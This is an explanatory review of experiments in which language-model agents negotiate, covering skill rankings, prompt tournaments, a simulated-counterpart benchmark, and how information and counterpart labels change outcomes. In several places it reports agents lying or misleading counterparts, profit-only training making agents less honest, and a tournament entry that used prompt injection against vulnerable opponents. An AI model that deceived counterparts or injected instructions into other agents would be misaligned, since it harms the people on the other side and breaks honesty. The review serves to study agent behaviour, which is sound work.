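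The team started with 326 models and screened them with a series of tests. To pass one test, a model had to walk away reliably when there was no zone of possible agreement. The final set had only 13 models, including a few that the team added as they were released. The results therefore describe fairly competent counterparts, but an anonymous agent on the open market could run on a model that failed the tests.

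Self-play shows how much of the possible joint surplus two copies of a model can find. In one of the job-offer cases, 23 pairs of business students reached 87 percent of the maximum. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96 percent, two of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 percent and two of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75 percent. The team then added software that made the model track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round. This helped the weaker performers most, raising Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86 percent, while GPT-5 rose only to 97 percent.

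The same software changed the rankings in cross-play. In the cases with several issues, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 ranked twelfth of the 13 models when none used the software and seventh when all did. So a buyer could correctly identify its counterpart's base model as ERNIE-4.5 and still misjudge how well the counterpart would negotiate.

To rank the models, the team estimated a skill score for each one from all the cross-play negotiations at once. The expected share of the surplus for one side is

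*share* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)),

where *d* is that side's skill minus the other side's, plus an adjustment for who speaks first and another for the role. If *d* is 0, the two sides split the surplus equally, and if *d* is 0.5, the stronger side gets 62 percent. Unlike the Elo ratings used in chess, the scores do not depend on the order of the matches, and they take account of how much each side got and not just who got more.

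The adjustments were large. In the homeowner's negotiation with the contractor, speaking first would by itself have left a model with 46 percent against an equally skilled opponent. The role mattered more, since one of the two roles alone was worth a split of about 62 to 38. A buyer that gets a poor price may therefore blame a strong opponent when the cause was its own weaker position.

The formula missed the actual share in a single negotiation by an average of 14 percentage points when tested on negotiations left out of the fitting. For the machined part, which has a surplus of 30, that is an error of about 4 in the price. Knowing the counterpart's model improves a buyer's guess about the average result over many deals much more than its guess about the next deal.

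Models also differed in how often they lied, as judged by another language model that read the transcripts and was not told which model had written them. The lie rate was 39.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 11.3 percent for Grok 4. A model's rate could also vary with the type of negotiation. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6 percent in the negotiations over several issues and 47 percent in the one over price alone, perhaps because haggling over a price leaves more room for unverifiable claims about costs and rival offers. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share.

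PieArena also tested GPT-5 against business students at the end of their negotiation course. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus, but it was always the buyer, so some of that advantage may have come from the role. In a hiring case where the roles varied, the students, who had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, took 54 percent, which is not significantly different from half.

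In December 2026 Yale publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) repeats the university's claim that the results give "some of the clearest answers yet" on which system wins, but does not name the models, the researchers or the winner. It is unclear whether the analysis is by the team behind PieArena, which reports different figures of 13 models and more than 25,000 transcripts.

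### A buyer with private information about demand

A single skill score is accurate only if a model is equally good at buying and selling. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found large exceptions. In their experiment, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer resells them for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they fail. The best contract produces a joint surplus of about 2,160 if demand is high and 960 if it is low, so a buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that it is low.

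Both agents knew everything else, including the odds and each other's discount factors. This made the negotiation a well-defined game of the kind Harsanyi described, so the researchers could compare the results with its equilibrium. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main self-play tests, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95 percent of the possible surplus, but they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

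When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. PieArena's formula cannot produce this pattern because it predicts the same split whenever the two sides have equal skill, as two copies do. The Qwen models seem to have been strong buyers, weak sellers or both.

When the three companies' best models negotiated with each other, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent as a seller and 67 percent as a buyer. When demand is high, a seller that keeps 48 percent instead of 27 earns about 450 more per contract. Within a given pair of companies, swapping the buyer's and seller's models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

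When two OpenAI models bought from the same GPT-5.2 seller, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 got 37.9 percent of the surplus, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. But Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller of the three flagship models, although it found nearly all of the available surplus in self-play. A buyer that assumed an expensive model would be a tough seller would have been wrong about Qwen3-Max.

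These habits also depended on how the agents communicated. When Liang and Xu let two copies of GPT-5-mini exchange only numerical offers, without messages, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent. A company's models may therefore favor sellers in a chat but neither side on a procurement platform that accepts only quantities and prices.

In self-play, 19.2 percent of negotiations between models in the cheapest tier ended in a contract that lost money for one side's principal, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none among the flagships. Every prompt included an instruction to reject such contracts.

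However, the discount factor in each agent's prompt, which set how patient the agent was, had the largest influence on the split. The researchers varied it between 0.4 and 0.9, and these settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation they could attribute to patience, model tier, demand and who made the first offer. An operator can choose any discount factor, so a counterpart that identified the model would still not know how patient the agent was.

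But each agent in the experiment knew the other's discount factor, and Liang and Xu left cases where agents have to guess it for later research. Patience may help an agent less if its counterpart doesn't know about it. The settings also varied very widely, which helps explain why prompts mattered so much here, while in reruns of a trial market for Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) the model made more difference than the instructions.

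### A tournament between prompts

The MIT competition kept the model the same and varied only the prompts. The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and the organisers then tested their prompts on a scenario the entrants had not seen, the sale of a used table. After getting the results, the entrants revised their prompts for the final round, in which agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In each of these three scenarios, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice. The entrants could not see their opponents' prompts, so each had to write instructions that would work against many unknown opponents. Vaccaro and colleagues count 180,098 negotiations, although an earlier draft gave about 120,000.

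GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and an interest in the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs). A prompt could score high on both. Over all negotiations, the warm agents earned more than the cold ones, although Walsh says many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. The warm agents also found more joint surplus, and their counterpart agents rated themselves more satisfied.

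Warm agents did better because they reached more deals, not because they got better terms. When negotiations over several issues ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made but reached an impasse more often. Suppose a warm agent gets 13 of a surplus of 30 and reaches a deal in nine negotiations out of ten, while a cold one gets 17 but reaches a deal in only six. The warm agent earns 11.7 per negotiation on average and the cold one 10.2, even though the cold one does better if only completed deals are counted. In negotiations over price alone, however, dominant agents claimed more even with the impasses counted.

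These are correlations between a prompt's style and its results. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written longer or more careful ones, and the comparison controlled only for dominance. Rerunning the tournament with friendly sentences added to or removed from the same prompts would be more convincing.

The results also depend on who entered. Suppose there are only two prompts, hard and soft, and the surplus is again 30. Two soft agents split it equally. A hard agent takes 18 from a soft one and leaves it 12, and two hard agents never agree. If a tenth of the field is hard, a hard prompt earns 16.2 on average and a soft one 14.7. If half the field is hard, the hard prompt earns 9 and the soft one 13.5. The two do equally well when a fifth of the field is hard. So if many of the entrants at MIT did write ruthless prompts, that may be why warm ones did well. The entry that used prompt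 injection also needed opponents that were vulnerable to it.

The organisers modelled their competition on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the "nice" ones did best. In those tournaments too, how well a program did depended on which others entered. Axelrod calculated that a very forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. It came twenty-fourth in the second, where other entrants had written programs that exploited forgiveness.

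An average over the agents that entered one tournament is therefore a poor guide to next year's opponents. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, instead treat each language-model agent as a strategy in a larger game, estimate what each earns against each of the others, and look for equilibria. In the example of hard and soft prompts, the field is in equilibrium when a fifth of the agents have hard prompts. This method estimates which agents people would keep using if everyone could switch, so it resembles a market more closely than a tournament does. It still covers only the agents that the researchers thought to include.

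### The difference between a large stake and useful information

Cross-play experiments show how much a buyer's result can vary with a counterpart it cannot identify, but not how much the buyer would gain by identifying that counterpart.

Suppose the buyer of the machined part can use a firm prompt or a flexible one, and the seller's agent is equally likely to run on model A or model B. The buyer's average gains are as follows.

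| Buyer's prompt | Against model A | Against model B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 18 | 10 |
| Flexible | 14 | 8 |

With the firm prompt, the buyer's result differs by 8 depending on the seller's model, which is the kind of figure cross-play produces. But the firm prompt is better against both models, so the buyer gains nothing by finding out which one it faces. Suppose instead that model B often walks away from firm buyers, and that the flexible prompt earns 12 against it instead of 8. A buyer that doesn't know the model should still be firm, for an average of 14. A buyer that knows the model can be firm with A and flexible with B, for an average of 15. Identifying the model is then worth 1, although the firm prompt's results against the two models still differ by 8.

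Knowing which model a counterpart uses can be more useful before the negotiation starts. A buyer with a choice of suppliers might approach the one whose agent runs on A, and a firm that knows which models its suppliers use can consider that when choosing its own model.

To estimate the value of identifying a counterpart during a negotiation, researchers would need a table like the one above for real agents, with several ways of bargaining tried against each counterpart. Most cross-play experiments give every model the same standard prompt, so they fill in only one row. The MIT tournament paired every prompt with every other, so it contains the data for such a table, but Vaccaro and colleagues mainly report averages across opponents.

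Even a complete table would show only what an ideal buyer could gain from knowing the seller's model. A real agent that learns it is facing Qwen3-Max may not know that Qwen3-Max was a weak seller in an experiment, or may know this and still bargain as before. *LLM Rationalis?* gives some reason to expect that it would bargain as before. The paper finds that human negotiators adapted to the situation and to their opponent, while four leading language models opened at the extremes of the possible range and aimed for fixed points regardless of their leverage. Others could easily predict an agent that behaved this way, but the agent would make little use of knowing which model it faced.

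## Experiments that change how much an agent knows of the other side's interests

A buyer should gain more from knowing a seller's lowest price than from knowing which model the seller's agent runs on. Researchers can measure how much an agent gains from knowing the other side's limits, urgency or priorities by repeating a negotiation and changing only that knowledge. In several such experiments the agents gained little, and in some they did worse with the knowledge than without it.

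### A counterpart made of formulas

When two language models bargain, one may do badly because of its own mistakes or because its opponent was unusually tough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* by introducing TERMS-Bench, a test in which every agent bargains over a price with the same simulated counterpart. The counterpart follows fixed formulas for all its decisions, and the researchers know everything about it that is hidden from the agent.

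Before each negotiation, the simulator gives each side a reservation price. It also gives the counterpart an urgency between 0 and 1 and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A third of the negotiations have an ordinary zone of possible agreement, a third have a zone and a counterpart in more of a hurry than usual, and a third have no zone, so the agent should walk away. The agent is the buyer half the time, makes the first offer half the time, and has up to ten rounds.

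Each time the agent makes an offer, the simulator goes through four steps:

1. It checks the offer against the counterpart's reservation price. If the offer is acceptable, the counterpart takes it with a probability that rises with the quality of the offer, the counterpart's urgency and the number of rounds played. The agent's recent concessions also matter, in a way that depends on the stance.
2. If the offer is beyond the counterpart's limit, the counterpart may walk away, but only from the fifth round on.
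3. Otherwise the counterpart makes a new offer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its reservation price, with some random noise.
4. The simulator picks a tone and a posture, and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. The message cannot change the price or the decision.

The counterparts come in six families, and the agent does not know which one it faces.

| Family | What drives its prices | What its language conveys |
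|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its own type | Its true stance |
| Taciturn | Mostly its own type | Nothing |
| Expressive | More the agent's recent offers | Its true stance |
| Strategic | More the agent's recent offers | Nothing |
| Stochastic | A mixture, with much random noise | A faint hint of its stance |
| Adversarial | Harsh reactions to the agent's offers, with an aggressive stance 80 percent of the time | Constant pressure |

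Suppose a candid seller of the machined part has a cost of 70, a medium urgency of 0.5 and a last price of 92. If the buyer has not been conceding, the default settings make a conciliatory seller ask about 84 next, a neutral one 86 and an aggressive one 88 or 89, before noise is added. An aggressive seller also concedes less to a buyer who gives way quickly, coming down only to about 91 if the buyer has been raising its offers by a tenth of the permitted price range each round.

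The seller's stance also affects how often firmness works. If the permitted prices span 100 and the buyer repeats an offer of 80 in the fifth round, the chance of acceptance is 71 percent with a conciliatory seller, 63 percent with a neutral one and 50 percent with an aggressive one. A buyer that works out the stance can therefore better judge whether to repeat its offer or raise it.

### Similar deal rates, different prices

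Zhang and colleagues put each of 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations, using the highest reasoning setting where a model had one. The 12 recent models all reached a deal in at least 95 percent of the negotiations where one was possible, and almost never agreed to one in the rest. The thirteenth, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, reached a deal in only 52 percent of the negotiations where one was possible.

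The models differed much more in what they earned. Surplus efficiency, the agent's average share of the available surplus with failed negotiations counted as zero, ranged from 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a surplus of 30 on the machined part, those shares are worth about 6 and 21. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from ByteDance, had the highest deal rate, at 99.9 percent, but a surplus efficiency of only 0.52. It would earn about 5 less per part than Opus 4.6, a difference that a firm would miss if it judged its agent by the number of deals closed.

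A very simple program, which gave up 30 percent of its remaining room with each offer, scored 0.39, easily beating GPT-4o-mini. The best models earned about three quarters of what a near-optimal program did. The high shares also partly reflect the counterpart's behaviour, since it keeps moving towards its own limit and never changes its method to exploit the agent. A real seller's agent might hold firmer and adapt its method to exploit the other side.

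The researchers also turned the negotiations into 192 purchasing decisions with resale values and handling costs. Opus 4.6 made $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best simple program. When they chained such decisions and charged the agents running costs, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions.

### True signals that lowered earnings

The candid and taciturn families use identical pricing formulas, as do the expressive and strategic ones, so if an agent does better against one member of a pair, the difference must come from the language. Candid and expressive counterparts write in a way that reflects their stance, which gives an agent strictly more information than it gets from taciturn and strategic ones.

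All 13 models earned less with the extra information. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically clear for nine of the models individually. The largest loss is only about 2 on the machined part, but there should have been none, because the simulated counterpart does not react to what the agent knows. An agent that could not use the tone could have ignored it and earned the same as before.

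Zhang and colleagues think the agents conceded too much in response to warm messages and reacted badly to pressure. A warm message from a candid seller is evidence that the seller is conciliatory, and conciliatory sellers are the most likely to accept an offer that the buyer repeats. The right response to warmth is therefore to hold firm, but the agents seem to have offered more money.

In a second version of the test, the researchers used price histories of 831 Amazon products and gave the agents a description of the product and its usual price. Knowing the price reduced the loss from informative language for all 11 models tested, by a median of 0.040, which is nearly two thirds of the largest loss in the original test. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

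### Where the rest of the surplus went

In every round, each agent also had to estimate the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance. For every recent model, the average error stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds, mostly because of the stance estimates. Under Bayesian updating, one would expect the error to shrink as offers came in. Selection may explain some of this, since easy counterparts tend to settle early and leave the difficult ones for the later rounds. Better estimates did not reliably go with better prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates and a surplus efficiency of 0.60, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and achieved 0.64.

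To find out why agents fell short of the near-optimal program, the researchers reran negotiations with more information in the agent's prompt. In one version, the agent received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, updated every round. In another, it received the type itself, including the reservation price. They then divided the shortfall into three parts:

*inference* = gain with correct probabilities − gain without help

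*uncertainty* = gain with the true type − gain with correct probabilities

*control* = gain of the near-optimal program − gain with the true type

If a buyer's agent earns 18 without help, 18.5 with the probabilities and 22 with the true type, while the program earns 24, the agent's shortfall is 6. Inference accounts for 0.5 of that, uncertainty for 3.5 and control for 2. The actual results for four models follow, as percentages of each model's shortfall.

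| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

GPT-4o-mini's shortfall barely shrank, even when the prompt stated the seller's lowest price. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the correct probabilities, but when given the true type, it did better than the near-optimal program. It could do so because the program has to infer the type.

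For the same reason, the label "uncertainty" is a little misleading. The program is also uncertain about the counterpart's type and chooses its offers from probabilities, so a player can in principle close the whole gap without learning the type. With correct probabilities, Opus 4.7 closed 1 percent of it. The program does have the advantage of knowing the simulator's formulas, and therefore how each type of counterpart will react. Most of what is labeled uncertainty in the table is thus probably the difficulty of turning probabilities into a good offer, especially without knowing what an aggressive seller will do next.

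This matters for any tool that tries to identify a counterpart, because such a tool will usually produce odds, such as a 70 percent chance that the seller is in a hurry. If agents like Opus 4.7 can use a definite fact but not a probability, the firm may do better to have ordinary software calculate an offer from the odds and give that offer to the agent.

The agents also adapted little in general. Each model had a recognisable way of making concessions, which changed much less with the counterpart's model family than it did from one model to another.

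### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that has been told the seller's lowest price needs only to aim near it, but in an integrative negotiation, knowing what the other side wants helps an agent only if it can turn that knowledge into trades. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by having two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and gave a ranked summary of the other side's priorities to one agent, both or neither. They ran each condition 100 times and repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1.

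They scored each result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the side's ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. It also made more negotiations fail, and the scores seem to cover only completed deals. If they do, counting failures as zero eliminates the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss by about two thirds.

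The agents had understood the information. The researchers used a language model to compare the reasoning each agent wrote before its offers with the other side's true priorities. By the middle of the negotiation, an informed buyer's statements about the seller's top five priorities were more than 70 percent accurate. Even uninformed agents did better than chance.

The agents had trouble using what they had worked out. Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to do the reverse. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. A seller that conceded on the model or the interior should have charged more in return, but the final price was within 1,000 dollars of the price when the buyer conceded. A more exact list of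 the buyer's wishes seems mainly to have given the seller more ways to accommodate the buyer.

In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed, while the importance of price to either side made little difference. This suggests anchoring, in which later offers stay close to an early number. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had set the opening prices themselves. If the opening price does have this effect, a buyer could gain more by proposing the first price than by researching the seller.

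Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the fault with a template. Before each offer, an agent had to name one thing it would give up, one thing it wanted in return, and the resulting package. Each package looked sensible on its own, but the buyer's packages did not fit with the seller's, and the contracts were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent.

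### When the uninformed side does better

In the car experiment, information did not help the side that had it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that ignorance could even be an advantage. Their agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's matched or exceeded the seller's.

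The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each negotiate the price of a kilogram of rice against a copy of itself, with 80 negotiations per condition. The seller's lowest acceptable price was between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's highest was between 2.10 and 3.00, so a deal was always possible. An informed agent knew the other side's exact limit, while an uninformed one knew only the range.

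With all five models, the uninformed side took more of the surplus than the informed side, contrary to the prediction of standard theory that the informed side will take most of it. Uninformed buyers got between 58 and 70 percent of the surplus when facing informed sellers, and uninformed sellers got between 62 and 68 percent when facing informed buyers. When both sides knew everything, the split was close to even. Nearly all negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so the uninformed agents' larger share did not come with more failed negotiations.

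The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the rice seller will accept no less than 1.80. A buyer who knows only the range opens near the bottom of it, perhaps at 1.25. About two thirds of uninformed agents' opening offers were beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent when both sides knew the limits. A buyer who knows the seller's limit rarely opens below it, and so gives up much of its bargaining room with its first offer. The uninformed side later conceded more than it would have with full information, but it had started so far away that it still finished ahead.

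The informed agents also conceded too much. They gave up more than agents did when both sides had full information, perhaps because they knew a deal existed and moved to secure it. An uninformed agent's extreme opening thus had an effect similar to that of an obstinate prompt in Abreu and Gul's model, although nobody had told the agent to be obstinate.

Messages explain part of the result. When the researchers let two copies of GPT-5.2 exchange only prices, the uninformed buyer lost about half its advantage and the uninformed seller lost little.

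Informed agents tried to mislead their counterparts. One Sonnet 4.6 seller that could go as low as $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". GPT-5.2 judged the informed agents' honesty at between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It also rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting. The informed agents still got the worse deals, so their misleading statements did not make up for their soft offers.

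Uninformed agents would probably lose their advantage against a counterpart that knows how to use its information. Each model in these experiments negotiated only against itself. The uninformed agents could also open at a convenient extreme of the range they were given, and a narrower range would have helped them less. There is also contrary evidence, since Cosentino and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues' earlier study of price bargaining as showing that agents can exploit private information.

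### Training an agent to use what it knows

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely. The reward depended only on the agent's own share of the surplus, not on whether the agent was honest.

Buyers trained to bargain with private knowledge of the seller's limit learned to use it. In that situation, they paid less than untrained buyers did, by about 45 percent of the surplus, which would be 13.5 on the machined part. The improvement was smaller when both sides knew the limits or neither did, as one would expect if the training taught the buyers to exploit an informational advantage. However, private knowledge was also the situation they had trained in, so familiarity could explain some of the difference.

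Trained sellers raised prices by 35 or 47 percent of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm. With the more effective algorithm, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers were making deals that lost money.

Training also made the agents less honest. The judge's score fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers, and honesty also fell for more expensive goods. The buyers' extra profit came largely from their messages, since it almost vanished in one test when the researchers removed them. The trained sellers relied on aggressive prices. Without messages, they kept their higher prices but closed only 2.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 63 percent with messages.

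When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, outcomes favored sellers, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides' combined gain fell by as much as 14 percent of the available surplus. A firm that trains its agent on profit alone may therefore gain against untrained counterparts, then lose some of that benefit once its counterparts are trained the same way.

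All of these results come from one eight-billion-parameter model with its reasoning switched off. Before training, that model did not show the advantage of ignorance, so it is uncertain how the larger models would respond to the same training.

### When everyone knows everything

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, varied what both sides knew across three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own figures. At the middle level, it also knew a coarse fact about the others, such as their order of preference. At the highest, it knew everyone's exact values and costs. Ten models, including several newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, negotiated mostly against copies of themselves.

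Full disclosure did the most damage in a double auction, a market in which several buyers and sellers submit prices. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price without talking. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

When agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4 percent. When they knew the exact values and costs, the results fell to 64.1 and 62.1 percent. All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with full disclosure, though some only slightly. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 93.6 to 92.0 percent.

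The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. For example, a buyer might value the machined part at 100 while the seller's cost is 70. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 88 to be safe and the seller might ask 80, and they trade at 84. If both know both figures, the seller asks 92 because the buyer could pay 100, and the buyer bids 76 because the seller could accept 70. The bid is then below the ask, so they don't trade and lose the surplus of 30.

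Game theory allows for such failures. With full information, any price from 70 to 100 is an equilibrium if both sides name it, and the agents have no way to agree on one. This would also explain why the losses were greatest where the last worthwhile trade had a wide margin. When the margin is only a few units wide, there is less to disagree about, and full disclosure increased the number of trades for several models.

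People seem to handle complete information better than the AI agents did. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports experiments with human traders in which complete information did not stop prices from converging to the competitive level. But prices take time to converge, and the AI agents had only one bid each. For a fair comparison, the agents would have to trade for several rounds to test whether their prices converge too.

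The effects varied more in negotiations between two agents. When the agents bartered two goods, full disclosure raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72 to 86 percent of the maximum joint gain, compared with telling agents only the other side's order of preference. It lowered GPT-6 Sol's result from 98 to 91 percent. GPT-6 Sol's agents made more counteroffers that improved their own position but reduced the joint gain. In markets where one side had more opportunity to make such counteroffers, that side gained 11 percentage points and the other lost 22.5.

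With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. Ten goods allow far more possible exchanges, and an order of preference is no longer enough to find the good ones. Mutual disclosure also helped in the car experiment. The informed seller lost out, but when both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined score was higher than when neither did.

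### Whether the results conflict

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments changed different things. TERMS-Bench changed only the agent's knowledge and kept the counterpart's formulas the same, so any loss from better information was the agent's own mistake. When both sides learn more, as in the auctions, each may also face a tougher opponent. Two agents can each use the information in a way that looks sensible from their own side and still fail to reach a deal.

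The number of rounds matters as well. The trades in rice and soap used the same midpoint rule as the auctions, but full information did no harm there, and agents reached deals in at least 98 percent of cases. Agents that had asked for too much could come down in the next round, which the single-round auctions did not allow.

The same difference may explain who benefits from private knowledge. Erdogan and colleagues ran a two-message version of price bargaining in which the first agent made a single final offer. All ten models earned more as sellers when they moved first and knew the buyer's limit than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. With both limits known, GPT-5.1 took 97 percent of the surplus as a seller when it made the offer and 0.4 percent when it responded, close to what Osborne and Rubinstein's theory predicts. In the auctions, giving exact figures to only one side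 also raised that side's share in all four models tested. These agents can evidently use a known limit to set a price when they have only one chance.

Agents are worse at using information about the other side's interests over a longer exchange, where they have to hold a position and time their concessions. For several models, the first mover's advantage shrank when the researchers allowed six messages instead of two, but Grok 4.7 kept most of its advantage. With full information and six messages, its sellers took 99 percent of the surplus when they moved first and 17 percent when they responded. For at least one current model, then, information remains useful in long negotiations.

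The effect of precise information depends on how hard the deal is to find. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in price bargaining, scoring how evenly the agents divided the surplus on a 100-point scale and counting failed negotiations as zero. When the range of prices acceptable to both sides was narrow, full disclosure raised the score of every mixed pair of models they tested, by 8 to 78 points. In one failed negotiation without disclosure, a seller with a cost of 22.4 said that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer, for whom the item was worth 26.6, took this into account and offered at most 26, which the seller also refused although it would have made a profit. With exact figures, the buyer would have known that the seller's claim was false. When the range was wide, the agents could find a deal without exact figures, and disclosing them made the division less even in the pairs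 that included GPT-5.1.

The researchers measure how evenly the gains are divided, but a principal would usually prefer to get more than half. GPT-5.1's low score for evenness with full information can therefore benefit the side that got the larger share. Before applying these results, a firm has to decide whether it wants the largest joint gain, as a marketplace operator might, or the best price for itself.

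Models differ too much for one general answer to cover them all. In the two-good trades, full disclosure lowered the joint gain for GPT-6 Sol and raised it for GPT-6 Luna, which is from the same company. A model can also act against its own reasoning. In price bargaining without full disclosure, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would have lost it money. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in the explanation it wrote alongside the decision. One buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it, even though it noted the loss of 13.6 and wrote that it should reject the offer. Software outside the model blocked the deal.

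Negotiators can get the benefit of exact information without fighting over it by giving it to a mediator. In a smaller test with four models, Erdogan and colleagues sent both sides' values to a third copy of the model, which was told to maximise the total gain and propose a trade for both sides to accept or refuse. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum, in the same markets where agents bargaining directly did better with rankings alone. However, the researchers supplied the mediator with correct values, and two strangers would each have a reason to send it false ones.

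## Experiments that change what an agent is told about who it faces

Suppose the software around the buyer's agent adds a line to its prompt saying that the supplier's messages come from a person. The price may change because people bargain differently from programs. It may also change because the agent treats its counterpart differently after reading the line, even if the line is false. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, call the first an opponent effect and the second an information effect. A counterpart that can choose its own description can produce an information effect by changing only that description.

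### A game against "yourself"

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether language models play differently depending on what they are told about their counterpart. Two models played 20 rounds. In each round, each model received 10 points and put between 0 and 10 into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 to each side. Each model ended the round with 16 points if both contributed everything, and with 10 if neither contributed. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor got 8 and the other got 18.

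GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. All four are now old models. The researchers used the system prompt to tell each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, told it to put its own payoff first, or gave it neither instruction. That made nine combinations of prompts, and the researchers ran 100 games of each under each description of the opponent.

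They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. The table gives the average change in a model's contribution per round when it read that it faced itself.

| Model | Both cooperative, original prompt | Both cooperative, reworded | Both selfish, original prompt | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
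| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, cooperative models contributed less when told they faced a copy of themselves, and selfish ones contributed more. Contributing more makes sense because a copy will probably make the same choice, which leaves only the options of 16 each or 10 each. The same reasoning applies to the cooperative models, yet they contributed less. Long and Teplica suspect that those models became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves, though the models seldom mentioned this in their written reasoning.

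Most of the effect disappeared with the reworded prompts. Across all nine combinations and four models, 26 of the 36 average changes exceeded one point with the original prompts, but only 2 did with the new ones. The researchers had also stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round and stopped asking for reasoning, so it is unclear which change mattered. Removing the repetition is a plausible explanation, since Sonnet 4's output in one of the original games included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder".

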